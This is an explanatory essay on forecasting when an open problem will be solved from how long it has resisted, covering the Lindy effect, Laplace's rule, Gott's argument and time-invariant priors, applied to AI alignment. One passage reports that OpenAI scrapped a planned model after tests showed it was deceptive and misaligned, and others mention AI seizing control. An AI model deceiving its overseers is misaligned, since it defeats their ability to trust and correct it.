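# Estimating when an unsolved research problem will be solved from how long it has resisted: Lindy, Laplace and semi-informative priors, applied to AI alignment

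## Estimating time to solution from time already spent

An elapsed-time prior is a forecast of when an open problem will be solved, based on little more than the time or effort people have already spent on it without success. It has three main versions. The Lindy effect is the tendency that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will last from then on. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success on the next attempt from a run of failures. Semi-informative priors generalise Laplace's rule. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses them to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. The same methods apply to AI alignment, the unsolved problem of making AI systems behave as people intend.

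A forecaster may know only that people have been trying to solve a problem for 26 years without success, and not what its subject is, how many people work on it, or whether they feel close. The elapsed time still helps in estimating how much longer the problem will stay open. If it were the sort of problem that gets solved within a year or two, somebody would very probably have solved it by now, so the 26 years are evidence against a quick solution. The evidence is limited, because plenty of problems that will be solved next year have also been open for a long time. An elapsed-time prior is a way to put numbers on this evidence.

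### Degrees of belief, and what failure does to them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists three main concepts of probability: a physical chance that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, such as a radium atom's chance of decaying within a given time; the support that evidence gives a claim, as when seismological data make an earthquake in California probable; and a person's degree of confidence, as when someone thinks it will probably rain. Forecasts about unsolved problems are degrees of confidence, because nobody knows of a mechanism that gives a theorem or an engineering method a fixed chance of being found each year, as physics does for radium decay. Davidson describes his own figures as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances". Two careful forecasters can therefore give different answers without either making an arithmetic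 mistake, and a forecast can change even if nothing about the problem has.

Degrees of belief should change in response to evidence, and the tool for working out the change is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. A fair die lands on 1 with probability 1/6, but given that it has landed on an odd number, the probability is 1/3. A person's probability before receiving some evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The same encyclopedia's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the standard rule for getting from one to the other, which philosophers call conditionalization: someone who becomes certain of new evidence should set the new probability of any statement to its old probability given that evidence.

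For an open problem, the evidence is usually another year without a solution. Suppose a forecaster thinks a problem is equally likely to be tractable, with a 10% chance of a solution each year, or stubborn, with a 1% chance each year. The chance of a solution in the first year is then 5.5%. A tractable problem stays unsolved for a year with probability 0.90 and a stubborn one with probability 0.99, so after one year without a solution, the probability that the problem is tractable falls only slightly, from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. A tractable problem stays unsolved for ten years with probability 0.35 and a stubborn one with probability 0.90, so after ten years without a solution, the probability that the problem is tractable falls to about 28%, and the chance of a solution in the eleventh year is 3.5%.

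Only the forecaster's beliefs have changed. The problem's yearly chance of being solved stayed the same, whichever kind of problem it was. The result also depends heavily on the starting weights, which were arbitrary. A forecaster who began 90% sure that the problem was tractable would still be 78% sure after the same ten failures, and would put the chance of a solution in the eleventh year at 8%. Failure lowers both forecasters' estimates, but ten years of it are too few to make them agree. Most of the disagreement over elapsed-time priors is about where the starting weights should come from.

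### Base rates and details

A forecaster can get starting weights from the details of the problem or from how similar cases turned out in the past. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Inside vs. outside view* calls a forecast from the details the inside view and a forecast from similar cases the outside view. The similar cases are the reference class, and the rate at which the event happened among them is the base rate.

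The standard illustration comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once belonged to a team writing a curriculum. In McKinsey Quarterly, he recalls asking a colleague, Seymour, how comparable teams had fared. Seymour roughly estimated that 40% had failed and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman argues that a big project can go wrong in many ways, most of them too unlikely for anyone to anticipate, but that at least one of them is likely to happen. The record of past projects reflects such problems, which a plan leaves out.

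An elapsed-time prior is a form of the outside view that uses very little evidence. Davidson illustrates this by asking what someone should believe about the coming years if they went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and have since received only a yearly report of the field's inputs and the news that AGI does not yet exist. This person has no idea whether the latest results are exciting. The Alignment Forum essay *How hard a problem is alignment*, by contrast, includes an attempt at an inside-view forecast for alignment. It estimates how hard the problem is, how much work people have put in so far and how far that work has got, and supports this with a detailed survey of recent progress.

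The inside view uses more information, and for a problem that is nearly finished it should do better, but it has the weakness Kahneman describes. The outside view requires somebody to choose similar cases, and an unprecedented problem may have none. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, takes this position on the related question of whether AI systems will seize control from humans. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said that no reference class exists for such an event and that any number for it is "someone's subjective opinion". Elapsed-time priors partly avoid this objection because they rely mainly on the problem's own record of failure, but somebody still has to choose the starting weights. That is a reason to treat the output as Davidson treats his, as a starting point to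 revise with whatever a forecaster knows about the details.

### Hazard rate and survival function

Statisticians have worked out the mathematics of waiting times by studying deaths, marriages and machine failures. Here the event is the solution of a problem, so a problem "survives" until someone solves it.

The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a problem is still unsolved after a time t. The hazard rate is the chance that someone solves it in the next short period, given that it is still unsolved. If 1,000 problems each had a hazard rate of 10% a year, about 900 would still be unsolved after one year.

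| Year | Open at the start | Solved during the year | Hazard rate | Open at the end | Survival function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 900 | 90 | 10% | 810 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 810 | 81 | 10% | 729 | 0.729 |

Before the first year begins, the chance that any one problem is solved in year 3 is 81 in 1,000, or 8.1%. Once the problem has gone unsolved for two years, the chance is 81 in 810, or 10%, which is the hazard rate for year 3. Stanford University's lecture notes *Survival analysis* give the general formula for discrete time: the hazard rate is the probability that the event happens at a given step, divided by the probability that it happens then or later. The probability of surviving several years is the product of the chances of getting through each one, so the chance that a problem is still unsolved after three years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

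In continuous time, the sums become integrals. Rodríguez's Princeton lecture notes, *Survival Models*, define the hazard λ(t) as the density of events at time t divided by S(t), and derive S(t) = exp(−∫λ(x)dx), with the integral running from 0 to t. A constant rate of 0.1 a year then gives a survival of 0.741 after three years, against 0.729 in the table. The difference comes only from dividing time into whole years. The hazard and survival functions determine each other, so a forecaster needs to specify only one.

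"How long should we expect it to stay open?" turns out to be an ambiguous question. With a hazard rate of 10% a year the average wait is ten years, yet half of the problems have fallen before the end of the seventh. The average can also fail to exist. Rodríguez's example is marriage: some people never marry, so nobody can compute a mean age at marriage for a whole population, although the survival function and the hazard rate remain perfectly well defined. Some research problems may be like that, with no solution to find. It is safer to ask for the chance of a solution within a stated period. For a problem that has already stood open for n years, the chance that someone solves it in the next k years is

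1 − S(n + k) / S(n).

In the table, a problem still unsolved after one year has a 19% chance (1 − 0.729/0.900) of being solved in the next two years.

The table began with a known hazard rate, which a forecaster doesn't have. Demographers estimate hazard rates from thousands of lives. A forecaster who wants a date for one particular open problem has a single observation, and it is censored, meaning that the event had not yet happened when observation ended. The forecaster can't estimate the shape of a survival function from one censored observation and has to assume it. The Lindy effect, Laplace's rule and Davidson's priors amount to different assumptions about that shape.

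### Alignment and the running example

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on the existential risks of AI, defines a system as aligned when its behaviour fits the values of whoever it is meant to serve, whether one person, an organisation or all of humanity. Alignment is difficult when the system is more capable than the people overseeing it. Solving alignment here means finding a method that makes even such systems behave as intended, though researchers disagree about what would qualify.

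People want to estimate when alignment will be solved partly to decide what to work on. The Alignment Research Center's eight employees, for example, are looking for a mathematical way to know in advance what an AI system will do, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian account of a New York Times article. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing Christiano's lectures, calls the work a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods completely fail. Such work is a sensible choice if alignment is likely to stay unsolved for a good while, but a poor one if ordinary engineering will solve it in two years.

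The other reason is to judge whether alignment can be solved before AI surpasses humans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, says in *The Problem* (2024) that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), MIRI researcher Aaron Scher said of building such systems that "we don’t know how to do that safely". If alignment will probably take longer to solve than those systems will take to arrive, that is an argument for slowing their development. On the forecasting site Metaculus, NMorrison (2023) asked a narrower question, whether OpenAI would announce by 30 June 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. Around September 2025 the forecast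 was 1%.

Some people think a date is the wrong thing to estimate. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI write that humanity would probably solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. They expect that even three hundred years would end in a confident wrong answer if nobody could make an AI radically smarter a few times and see what happens, since the first serious error would kill everyone. Elapsed-time priors assume that another trial follows every failure. That has been true every year so far, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it will stop being true at some point, and a survival function cannot represent a failure that leaves nobody to try again.

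The running example treats alignment as open since the end of 2000. This start date is a disputable convention, since the history of the field offers several others. The first failed calendar year is then 2001, and the twenty-sixth is 2026. The quantity to estimate is the chance of a solution in the ten years from 2027 to 2036, which is 1 − S(36)/S(26) in the notation above.

The example also assumes that nobody has solved alignment yet. Few researchers would dispute this, even optimistic ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about future ones. His colleague Jan Leike says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models are not really superhuman yet. The Information's *Aligning AI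 With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned.

In Transformer's article, Adrià Garriga-Alonso comes closest to dissenting. He left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. His claim is about how soon the problem will be solved, and he bases it on knowledge of the details. A forecaster persuaded by it should expect a solution sooner than the running example implies, but can still accept the example's 26 failed years.

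## Hazard rates and the Lindy effect

Getting a number from the running example requires a survival function, and the Lindy effect supplies one. The effect is named after Lindy's, a New York restaurant where people in show business met to discuss who was doing well. Goldman (1964), in *Lindy's Law*, a television column for The New Republic, reported their belief that a television comedian's life expectancy is "proportional to the total amount of his exposure on the medium". But his examples suggest that more exposure shortens a career. A comedian who took on a weekly programme would probably not survive the first season, while one who kept to occasional specials could last much longer.

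The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot used the name "Lindy effect" in 1982 for a different idea, that however much work a person has produced so far, they will on average produce as much again. Nassim Taleb's *Antifragile* (2012) applied this to anything without a natural limit on its lifespan. If a book has been in print for forty years, Taleb expects it to stay in print for another forty, and if it lasts ten more years, he then expects another fifty. By the same reasoning, a problem that has been open for 26 years should stay open for about 26 more.

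### The power-law survival function

People use the name for several different claims, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, points out. The broad claim is only that expected remaining life increases with age. The narrow claim is that remaining life equals age, where "remaining life" can mean either the average or the median, the point by which half of such things have ended. Ord cites a proof by Iddo Eliazar that a narrow claim can hold at every age only if lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, which has a power-law survival function:

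S(t) = (t₀/t)^α, for t ≥ t₀.

Here t₀ is the age at which counting starts, and the exponent α sets how fast survival falls. The hazard rate is α/t. With α = 1, a problem open for 10 years has a hazard rate of 10% a year, and one open for 100 years has a rate of 1% a year.

For a problem that has been open for n years, the chance that it stays open for another k years is S(n + k)/S(n) = (n/(n + k))^α. The starting age t₀ cancels out, so for a given α the chance depends only on the ratio of k to n. A 10-year-old problem therefore has the same chance of lasting 10 more years as a 100-year-old problem has of lasting 100 more. The whole distribution of remaining waiting times, including its median and average, scales in proportion to the problem's age.

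The median remaining wait is n(2^(1/α) − 1), which equals n when α = 1. Adding up the chances over every future k gives the average remaining wait, n/(α − 1), which equals n when α = 2. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite because a few extremely long waits dominate it. So the median and the average can't both equal the age, and anyone who holds the narrow version has to pick one. In the running example, Mandelbrot and Taleb's version, which uses the average, gives a chance of 1 − (26/36)², or 48%, that alignment is solved in 2027 to 2036. The median version gives 1 − 26/36, or 28%.

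### When elapsed time carries no information

A constant hazard rate is the boundary case for the Lindy effect. If the forecaster knows the rate, the time already spent on the problem makes no difference to the forecast. Statisticians call such a process memoryless. The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, gives the example of an excited atom that decays with an average lifetime of 20 minutes. Someone who learns that the atom has already lasted 15 minutes should make the same forecast as someone who saw it become excited a moment ago. If researchers solved alignment-like problems at a known rate of 10% a year, the chance of a solution in the next ten years would be 63%, whether the problem had been open for 26 years or 260.

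If the hazard rate really declines with age, the Lindy effect occurs even when the rate is known. Taleb has this sort of case in mind when he describes things that grow sturdier as they survive shocks. If the rate rises steeply with age, as it does for adult humans, the effect reverses, and older people can expect fewer remaining years.

Ord's main result is that the Lindy effect can apply to research problems even if they don't get harder with time, because the forecaster doesn't know the hazard rate.

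### How sorting produces the effect

The table follows 1,000 hypothetical problems, half easy and half hard, like the tractable and stubborn ones in the first section. Researchers solve the easy ones at a rate of 10% a year and the hard ones at 0.5%, and each problem keeps its own rate for as long as it stays open. The rates are continuous, so after t years a fraction e^(−0.1t) of the easy problems and e^(−0.005t) of the hard ones are still open.

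| Years open | Easy problems still open | Hard problems still open | Easy share | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 5.25% |
| 10 | 184 | 476 | 28% | 3.15% |
| 26 | 37 | 439 | 8% | 1.24% |
| 50 | 3 | 389 | 1% | 0.58% |

After 26 years, only about 8% of the problems still open are easy ones, and the average hazard rate has fallen from 5.25% to about 1.2% a year. (With annual compounding, the easy share is 7% and the rate is still about 1.2%.) The average has fallen because researchers have solved most of the easy problems, not because any problem has become harder. Ord calls this winnowing.

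A single problem of unknown type has a 34% chance of being solved in its first ten years. If it is still unsolved after 26 years, the chance of a solution in the next ten is 9%.

Ord's own calculation allows for more than two rates. He supposes, following Laplace, that the hazard rate k is constant but could lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum K, with every value equally likely. A problem with rate k is still open after t years with probability e^(−kt). Averaging that over all the possible values of k gives

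S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt).

As t grows, e^(−Kt) approaches zero and leaves 1/(Kt), a power law with α = 1. The forecaster's hazard rate, averaged over the possible values of k, approaches 1/t. This is the median version of the narrow Lindy effect, and it comes entirely from the forecaster's uncertainty about k, which is itself constant.

Ord gives the example of an atom of a radioactive isotope whose half-life is unknown. The longer the atom lasts, the longer an observer should expect it to keep lasting. He distinguishes an empirical Lindy effect, which appears in the recorded lifespans of many things, from an epistemic one, which describes how someone's estimates change. Experiments can't test the epistemic kind, so we can only ask whether the starting beliefs were reasonable. There is only one alignment problem to observe, so a forecast of when it will be solved has to rely on the epistemic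 kind.

### Hazard rates that rise

More surprisingly, the result also holds when the hazard rate increases with time. Ord lets the hazard rate be k·t^β, where the forecaster knows the exponent β but not the size k, and again treats every k from 0 to K as equally likely. The averaged survival function then approaches a power law with α = β + 1. If every problem's hazard rate rises in proportion to its age (β = 1), α is 2.

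This works because surviving a rising hazard rate for 26 years is strong evidence that a problem's k is tiny. With β = 1, the plausible values of k shrink roughly as 1/t². The hazard rate multiplies k by only t, so its estimate still falls, as 2/t. The rise doubles the estimated hazard rate at any given age, from 1/t to 2/t, but older problems still have longer expected waits than younger ones.

The result has two limits. First, if the hazard rate grows exponentially, as it could if research effort keeps compounding, the Lindy effect disappears in the long run. The same averaging over hazard rates that all grow by 5% a year gives an estimate that levels off at about 5% a year. Second, k must be able to come arbitrarily close to zero. In the table above it can't go below 0.5%, so the average hazard rate has almost stopped falling by year 50, and the forecast barely lengthens after that.

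The assumptions so far give very different answers to the running example, all for a problem with the same 26 years of failure:

| Assumption about the hazard rate | Chance of a solution, 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|
| Constant, known to be 10% a year | 63% |
| Constant, known to be 0.5% a year | 5% |
| Constant, equally likely at the outset to be 10% or 0.5% | 9% |
| Constant, anywhere from 0 to 10% | 24% |
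| Constant, anywhere from 0 to 50% | 28% |
| Rising in proportion to age, size almost unknown | 48% |

Raising the maximum rate from 10% to 50% makes little difference, because 26 years of failure have already ruled out the high rates. The forecast depends much more on the starting weight given to low rates, so the Lindy effect alone doesn't determine it. The forecaster who allowed only 10% or 0.5% put half of the starting weight on 0.5% and ends up with a forecast of 9%. Spreading the weight evenly from 0 to 10% puts only a twentieth of it at 0.5% or below and gives a forecast of 24%.

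### Gott's argument

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the α = 1 rule without mentioning hazard rates. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, when it was eight years old. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations, but he had no reason to think he was visiting at a special moment in the Wall's history either (Gott 1997, *A grim reckoning*). There was therefore a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. The Wall would last another three times its current age if he was at the beginning of that middle half, and another third of its current age if he was at the end. He told a friend that there was a 50% chance it would stand for between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

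Gott (1993) published the general argument in Nature. He called its premise the Copernican principle, after the astronomer who moved the Earth from the centre of the universe: an observer should not assume that their position is special. Applied to time, the principle makes the fraction of a thing's life that has already passed equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Something that is n years old will end within m more years only if that fraction is already greater than n/(n + m). The chance of that is

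m/(n + m).

For alignment, with n = 26 and m = 10, this is 10/36, or 28%. Gott usually gives a 95% range for the remaining time, from 1/39 to 39 times the present age. For alignment, that puts a solution between eight months and 1,014 years from now.

In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) checks his ranges against events. He reports that of the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his Nature paper came out, 40 had closed, all within their ranges. He also reports that, assuming nobody would stay in office past the age of 100, his ranges were right for 295 of the 313 world leaders in power that day and wrong for 17, with one case still undecided.

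These results are less impressive than they look. The top of each range is more than 1,500 times the bottom, and Ord shows that the method must be right about as often as its stated confidence level for any large group observed at random moments, whatever the true survival function. If we estimated each person's remaining life as equal to their age, once in every year of their life, half of the estimates would be too high and half too low, but they would be far too short for children and far too long for the old. The median remaining life from a life table would also be too high half the time and too low half the time, but with much smaller errors.

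### Caves's objection

Caves made the same complaint with individual cases. By Gott's rule, a woman celebrating her 50th birthday has a one in two chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. Gott would not use the rule at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin, and he writes that life tables predict a person's lifespan better. But at 46 he applied the rule to himself and concluded that he would live for between 1.2 and 1,806 more years.

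Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, raises a deeper objection to Gott's argument. He agrees that half of all the things in progress at a random moment are in the first half of their lives, but this applies when the observer doesn't know a thing's age. Once the observer learns that the age is n, the relevant comparison is with other things that have reached age n. The fraction of those that will last another k years is S(n + k)/S(n), as in the running example, and the Copernican principle places no restriction on the survival function S.

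Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered Gott a $1,000 bet, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined. He later said that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that his rule should do well for all 24 together. All six dogs had died by the middle of 2008. Caves accepts that the rule suits the whole sample, but says that nobody would pay attention to Gott if that were all he claimed.

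Someone forecasting alignment is like the owner of one of the dogs, because they want to know about one particular problem, with an assumed age of 26 years. So Caves's objection applies, and the Copernican principle can't justify the 28% without some assumption about the survival function.

### What the two sides agree on

Gott has also given the argument in Bayesian form. He starts with a prior for the total duration T that is proportional to 1/T, which treats every order of magnitude as equally likely. He then multiplies by another 1/T, because an observer is less likely to observe a long-lived thing at any particular age. The result is proportional to 1/T² for every duration longer than the present age, which is the power law with α = 1.

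Caves replies that this leaves out the fact that the chance of finding something in progress is proportional to its total duration, T. This factor cancels the second 1/T, which leaves the original prior, minus the durations that the present age has ruled out. To get Gott's rule, the observer would need to start with a prior of 1/T².

Gott replies that the extra factor of T belongs in the calculation only if the prior comes from data on past durations. Someone who is ignorant of the scale should use 1/T for whatever they find in progress. The philosophers Monton and Kierland defend him on similar grounds in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. They say that a forecaster may take the prior to describe the things that exist now, so it already includes the factor. They add that Caves assumes that starting times are spread evenly through history and that observers are equally likely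 to arrive at any stage. Evidence against either assumption would stop the terms from cancelling.

Monton and Kierland don't defend Gott's exact numbers in most cases. In their example, a visitor who knows nothing about geysers finds one that has been erupting for ten minutes and another that has been erupting for ten years, and should expect the second to continue for longer. The philosopher Elliott Sober had objected that someone without data should collect some. Monton and Kierland reply that data may be hard to get, and that the visitor would surely be more surprised to see the older geyser stop. Knowing something about geysers would change the size of the difference, and knowing something about certain other things, such as people, would reverse its direction.

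The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Caves agrees that Gott's rule is the best bet when nobody can identify a time scale for the phenomenon. *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2022) also finds Gott's arguments flawed but one of his conclusions plausible. It finds that conclusion mathematically equivalent to a version of Laplace's rule that doesn't depend on how finely one divides time into trials. The two sides still disagree about how often forecasters know too little to identify a time scale.

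Caves thinks the answer for human activities is hardly ever. In 1996 Gott applied the rule to the Chicago White Sox, who had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. The rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, whereas assuming an equal chance for each of the 30 teams every year gives 26%. They won in 2005. One win is weak evidence, but the example is closer to an open research problem than the dog is, because both involve waiting for a success. For alignment, a record of how long other hard problems took to solve would supply the missing time scale.

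Alignment raises another difficulty, which Monton and Kierland call an observational selection effect. If a tour bus takes visitors to a geyser because it is about to erupt, they can't infer how long eruptions last from the fact that this one is only ten minutes old. People are asking in 2026 when alignment will be solved partly because AI systems have recently become powerful. So 2026 is not a random moment in the history of the problem, and Gott's rule can't account for that.

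### Whether the problem itself gets harder

A research problem's own hazard rate could also fall. Researchers tend to try their most promising ideas first, so the ideas left after 26 years may be worse than the ones they began with. Researchers, students and funders also turn away from a field that isn't making progress, and fewer attempts in a year mean a lower chance of success that year. Better tools or more researchers raise the rate, and a method from another field can raise it suddenly.

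The record of a single problem can't show whether its hazard rate has fallen or whether it was a hard problem from the start. Suppose a problem's hazard rate did fall, from 5.25% a year to 3.15% after ten years and 1.24% after 26, as in the last column of the table of easy and hard problems. It would have the same survival function as a problem drawn at random from that mixed group, so the chance of 26 years without a solution is 47.6% under either explanation. Evidence changes the balance between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than the other, so the forecaster remains as unsure between them as before. The same would be true if the problem went unsolved for another century or were solved next year.

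Ord notes that an observer could tell the difference by inspecting each object closely or by running repeated experiments on one of them. Repeated experiments are impossible on a research problem, because it can be first solved only once. An observer can therefore only inspect the problem closely, by counting how many people still work on it or asking whether they have run out of ideas they think are worth trying. Both methods give inside-view evidence.

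The ten-year forecast is 9% under both explanations, but the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to put more people on the problem. If the hazard rate fell because researchers left, hiring could bring it back up. If the rate was always 0.5% a year, doubling the effort might at best double it to 1%, raising the chance of a solution within ten years from about 5% to about 10%. If the good ideas have run out, new people will get through the poor ones faster, which may help very little.

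## Laplace's rule of succession for a problem not yet solved

The Lindy forecasts depended on how much starting weight the forecaster gave to low hazard rates. Laplace's rule of succession sets those weights by assuming that every possible chance of success per trial is equally likely at the start. The forecaster divides the problem's history into trials, and the rule converts the number of failed trials into a forecast. In the running example, each calendar year since 2000 is one trial.

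Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces the method to an essay by Thomas Bayes, which Richard Price published in 1764, after Bayes's death. Laplace arrived at it a decade later, apparently on his own. In his best-known example, he took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. Zabell thinks Laplace may have been ridiculed more for this than for anything else he wrote, since everyone has better reasons to expect the sunrise than a count of past ones. For an open problem, the same arithmetic applies to a count of failures instead of successes.

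### Deriving the rule

Suppose each trial has the same chance p of solving the problem, and the forecaster has no idea what p is. The forecaster then starts with a uniform belief about p, so p is as likely to lie between 0 and 10% as between 50% and 60%.

A problem with chance p goes unsolved for n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. For 26 trials, that is 77% if p is 1%, 6% if p is 10%, and about one in 67 million if p is 50%. Multiplying the starting weight of each p by this probability and adding up the results over every p from 0 to 1 gives

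∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

This is the chance, judged before any work begins, that the first n trials all fail, so it is the survival function S(n). The chance that the next trial fails as well is S(n + 1)/S(n), or (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it succeeds is therefore

1/(n + 2),

which is the rule of succession for a run of failures. In the same way, the chance of a solution within the next m trials is 1 − S(n + m)/S(n), or

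m/(n + m + 1).

A research problem doesn't obviously have a fixed chance p, the way a bent coin has a fixed chance of landing heads. Zabell describes a version of the rule that doesn't need one. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an urn holding a finite number of balls, each black or white, with every proportion of black balls equally likely. If the first m balls drawn are all black, the chance that the next is black is (m + 1)/(m + 2), however many balls the urn holds. Two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, had found the same result in 1799.

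Zabell shows why the urn and the unknown p lead to the same answer. In both cases, the forecaster treats every total number of successes as equally likely and the trials as exchangeable, meaning that the order of successes and failures doesn't affect the probability of a sequence. Anyone who accepts both conditions has to accept the rule, whether or not p refers to anything real. For alignment, exchangeability is doubtful, because many more people worked on the problem in 2026 than in 2001, which makes 2026 a bigger trial.

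### The running example

After 26 years without a solution, the rule gives a 1 in 28 chance, or 3.6%, of solving alignment in 2027. The chance for each later year is lower because it assumes that alignment was not solved in any earlier year. If alignment is still unsolved at the start of 2036, the chance for that year is 1 in 37, or 2.7%. The chance of a solution in the ten years from 2027 to 2036 is 10/37, or 27%. Using 3.6% for every year, without updating after each failure, would give 30%.

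The chance of a solution reaches one half when m equals n + 1, so the median wait is 27 years, to the end of 2053. Each further year without a solution makes the median wait a year longer. The average wait is infinite, as it is for the power law with α = 1.

Under Laplace's rule, the chance that a problem stays open shrinks towards zero over very long periods. The rule gives a probability of 27/1,027, or 2.6%, that alignment is still unsolved a thousand years from now. So anyone who uses it has assumed that a solution exists, which amounts to an impossibility weight of zero. Zabell reports that philosophers met the same difficulty with general laws. Under the rule, seeing a hundred black ravens makes it likely that the next one is black, but not that a million ravens are all black. The philosophers regarded this as a serious setback for Laplace's approach to learning from experience.

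### Even odds in the first year

Before the first trial, n is 0 and the rule gives a 50% chance that the trial succeeds. A forecaster who used it at the start of 2001 would have put the chance of solving alignment at 50% by the end of that year and at 10/11, or 91%, by the end of 2010. The same forecaster would give even odds that mathematicians will settle any new conjecture within a year.

These figures come from the uniform starting belief, which puts half of its weight on values of p above 50% and only 0.5% on values below 0.5%. After 26 failures, the weight on values above 10% falls from 90% to about 6%, but the weight on values below 0.5% rises only to about 13%. Low values of p still have little weight, which is why the forecast here is 27%, compared with 9% for the forecaster who put half of the starting weight on a rate of 0.5%.

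The overestimate in the first year therefore still affects a forecast made in 2026. How much depends on the chance a reasonable person in 2000 would have given alignment of being solved in the first year. If they would have said one in three, the rule is now only slightly too optimistic, but if they would have said one in 300, it is much too optimistic. Semi-informative priors deal with this by letting the forecaster choose the first-trial probability.

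### The length of a trial

Treating each year as one trial is convenient but arbitrary for alignment, and the choice of trial length changes the forecast. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists, Ada and Byron, who have recorded no earthquakes in their region for ten years and want to forecast the next ten. Ada treats the decade as one failed trial and gets a 1 in 3 chance of an earthquake. Byron treats it as ten failed trials of a year each and gets 10/21, or 48%. Their forecasts differ because they started with different beliefs. Before the records began, Ada's uniform prior over the chance of an earthquake per decade implied a 50% chance of one in the first ten years, while Byron's uniform prior over the chance per year implied 91%.

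A little algebra shows how much the choice matters. If each trial lasts d years, the problem has been open for T years and the forecast covers the next t years, then the chance of a solution is

t/(T + t + d).

Using trials of d years has the same effect as adding d years of failure to the record. The choice of d matters a lot when T and t are both short, and very little when either is long. The table gives the chance of a solution in the next ten years.

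| Years without a solution | Two-year trials | One-year trials | One-month trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 71% | 77% | 83% |
| 10 | 45% | 48% | 50% |
| 26 | 26.3% | 27.0% | 27.7% |

Switching from two-year to one-month trials raises the forecast by more than ten percentage points for a problem that people have worked on for two years, but by about one and a half for alignment, which people have worked on for 26 years.

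### The time-invariant version

Sevilla and Erdil remove d by modelling successes without trials. They suppose that successes follow a Poisson process, arriving at random at a constant average rate of λ a year, and that the forecaster knows only that λ is greater than zero. Such a forecaster should reach the same conclusion whether they measure time in months or in years. Sevilla and Erdil show that only a prior proportional to 1/λ meets this condition. Like Gott's prior for durations, it gives every order of magnitude the same weight. These weights add up to infinity, so the prior isn't a proper probability distribution, but the forecaster can still update it, and enough evidence turns it into one.

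After S successes in T years, the chance of no success in the next t years is then (1 + t/T)^(−S). Sevilla and Erdil apply this to earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. Using the last three, they get a 62% chance of another between mid-2022 and the start of 2030, whereas Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. Using the last fourteen, which go back to 1906, they get 56%, and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives about 60%. The starting belief matters less as successes accumulate, but this can't help forecast when a research problem will be solved, because the first success is the solution.

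With no successes at all, the formula breaks down. When S is 0, it gives a probability of 1 that no success will ever occur, however short the record. The prior puts infinite weight on rates arbitrarily close to zero, and no run of failures can count against such rates. A single success would rule them out, because a rate of almost zero would almost never produce one. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success to the record. The chance of a solution in the next t years becomes

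t/(T + t),

which is 10/36, or 27.8%, in the running example.

This is Gott's formula. Adding a success multiplies the prior by λ, which cancels the 1/λ and leaves every rate equally likely. Ord started from the same prior but set a maximum rate. Sevilla and Erdil remark in a note that adding a success has the same effect as assuming that the observer is equally likely to look at any point in time, which was Gott's premise. Caves's objection to that premise therefore also applies to the added success, unless a forecaster has another reason to include it.

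Sevilla and Erdil derive t/(T + t) in two ways. The first, which they credit to Eric Neyman, applies Laplace's rule to trials whose length d shrinks to zero. The second uses a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that favours hypotheses a short computer program can express. They consider only programs that print k zeros and then ones forever, and give each a weight of about 1/k². After a long run of zeros, this leads to the same formula.

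The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because all three routes make very low rates of success unlikely from the outset. Laplace's uniform prior in effect adds one virtual success and one virtual failure to the record, and as the trials get shorter, the failure becomes negligible but the success remains. The 1/k² weighting is the same prior that Caves said Gott's rule needed. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is a poor guide for anyone with good reason to expect a long wait.

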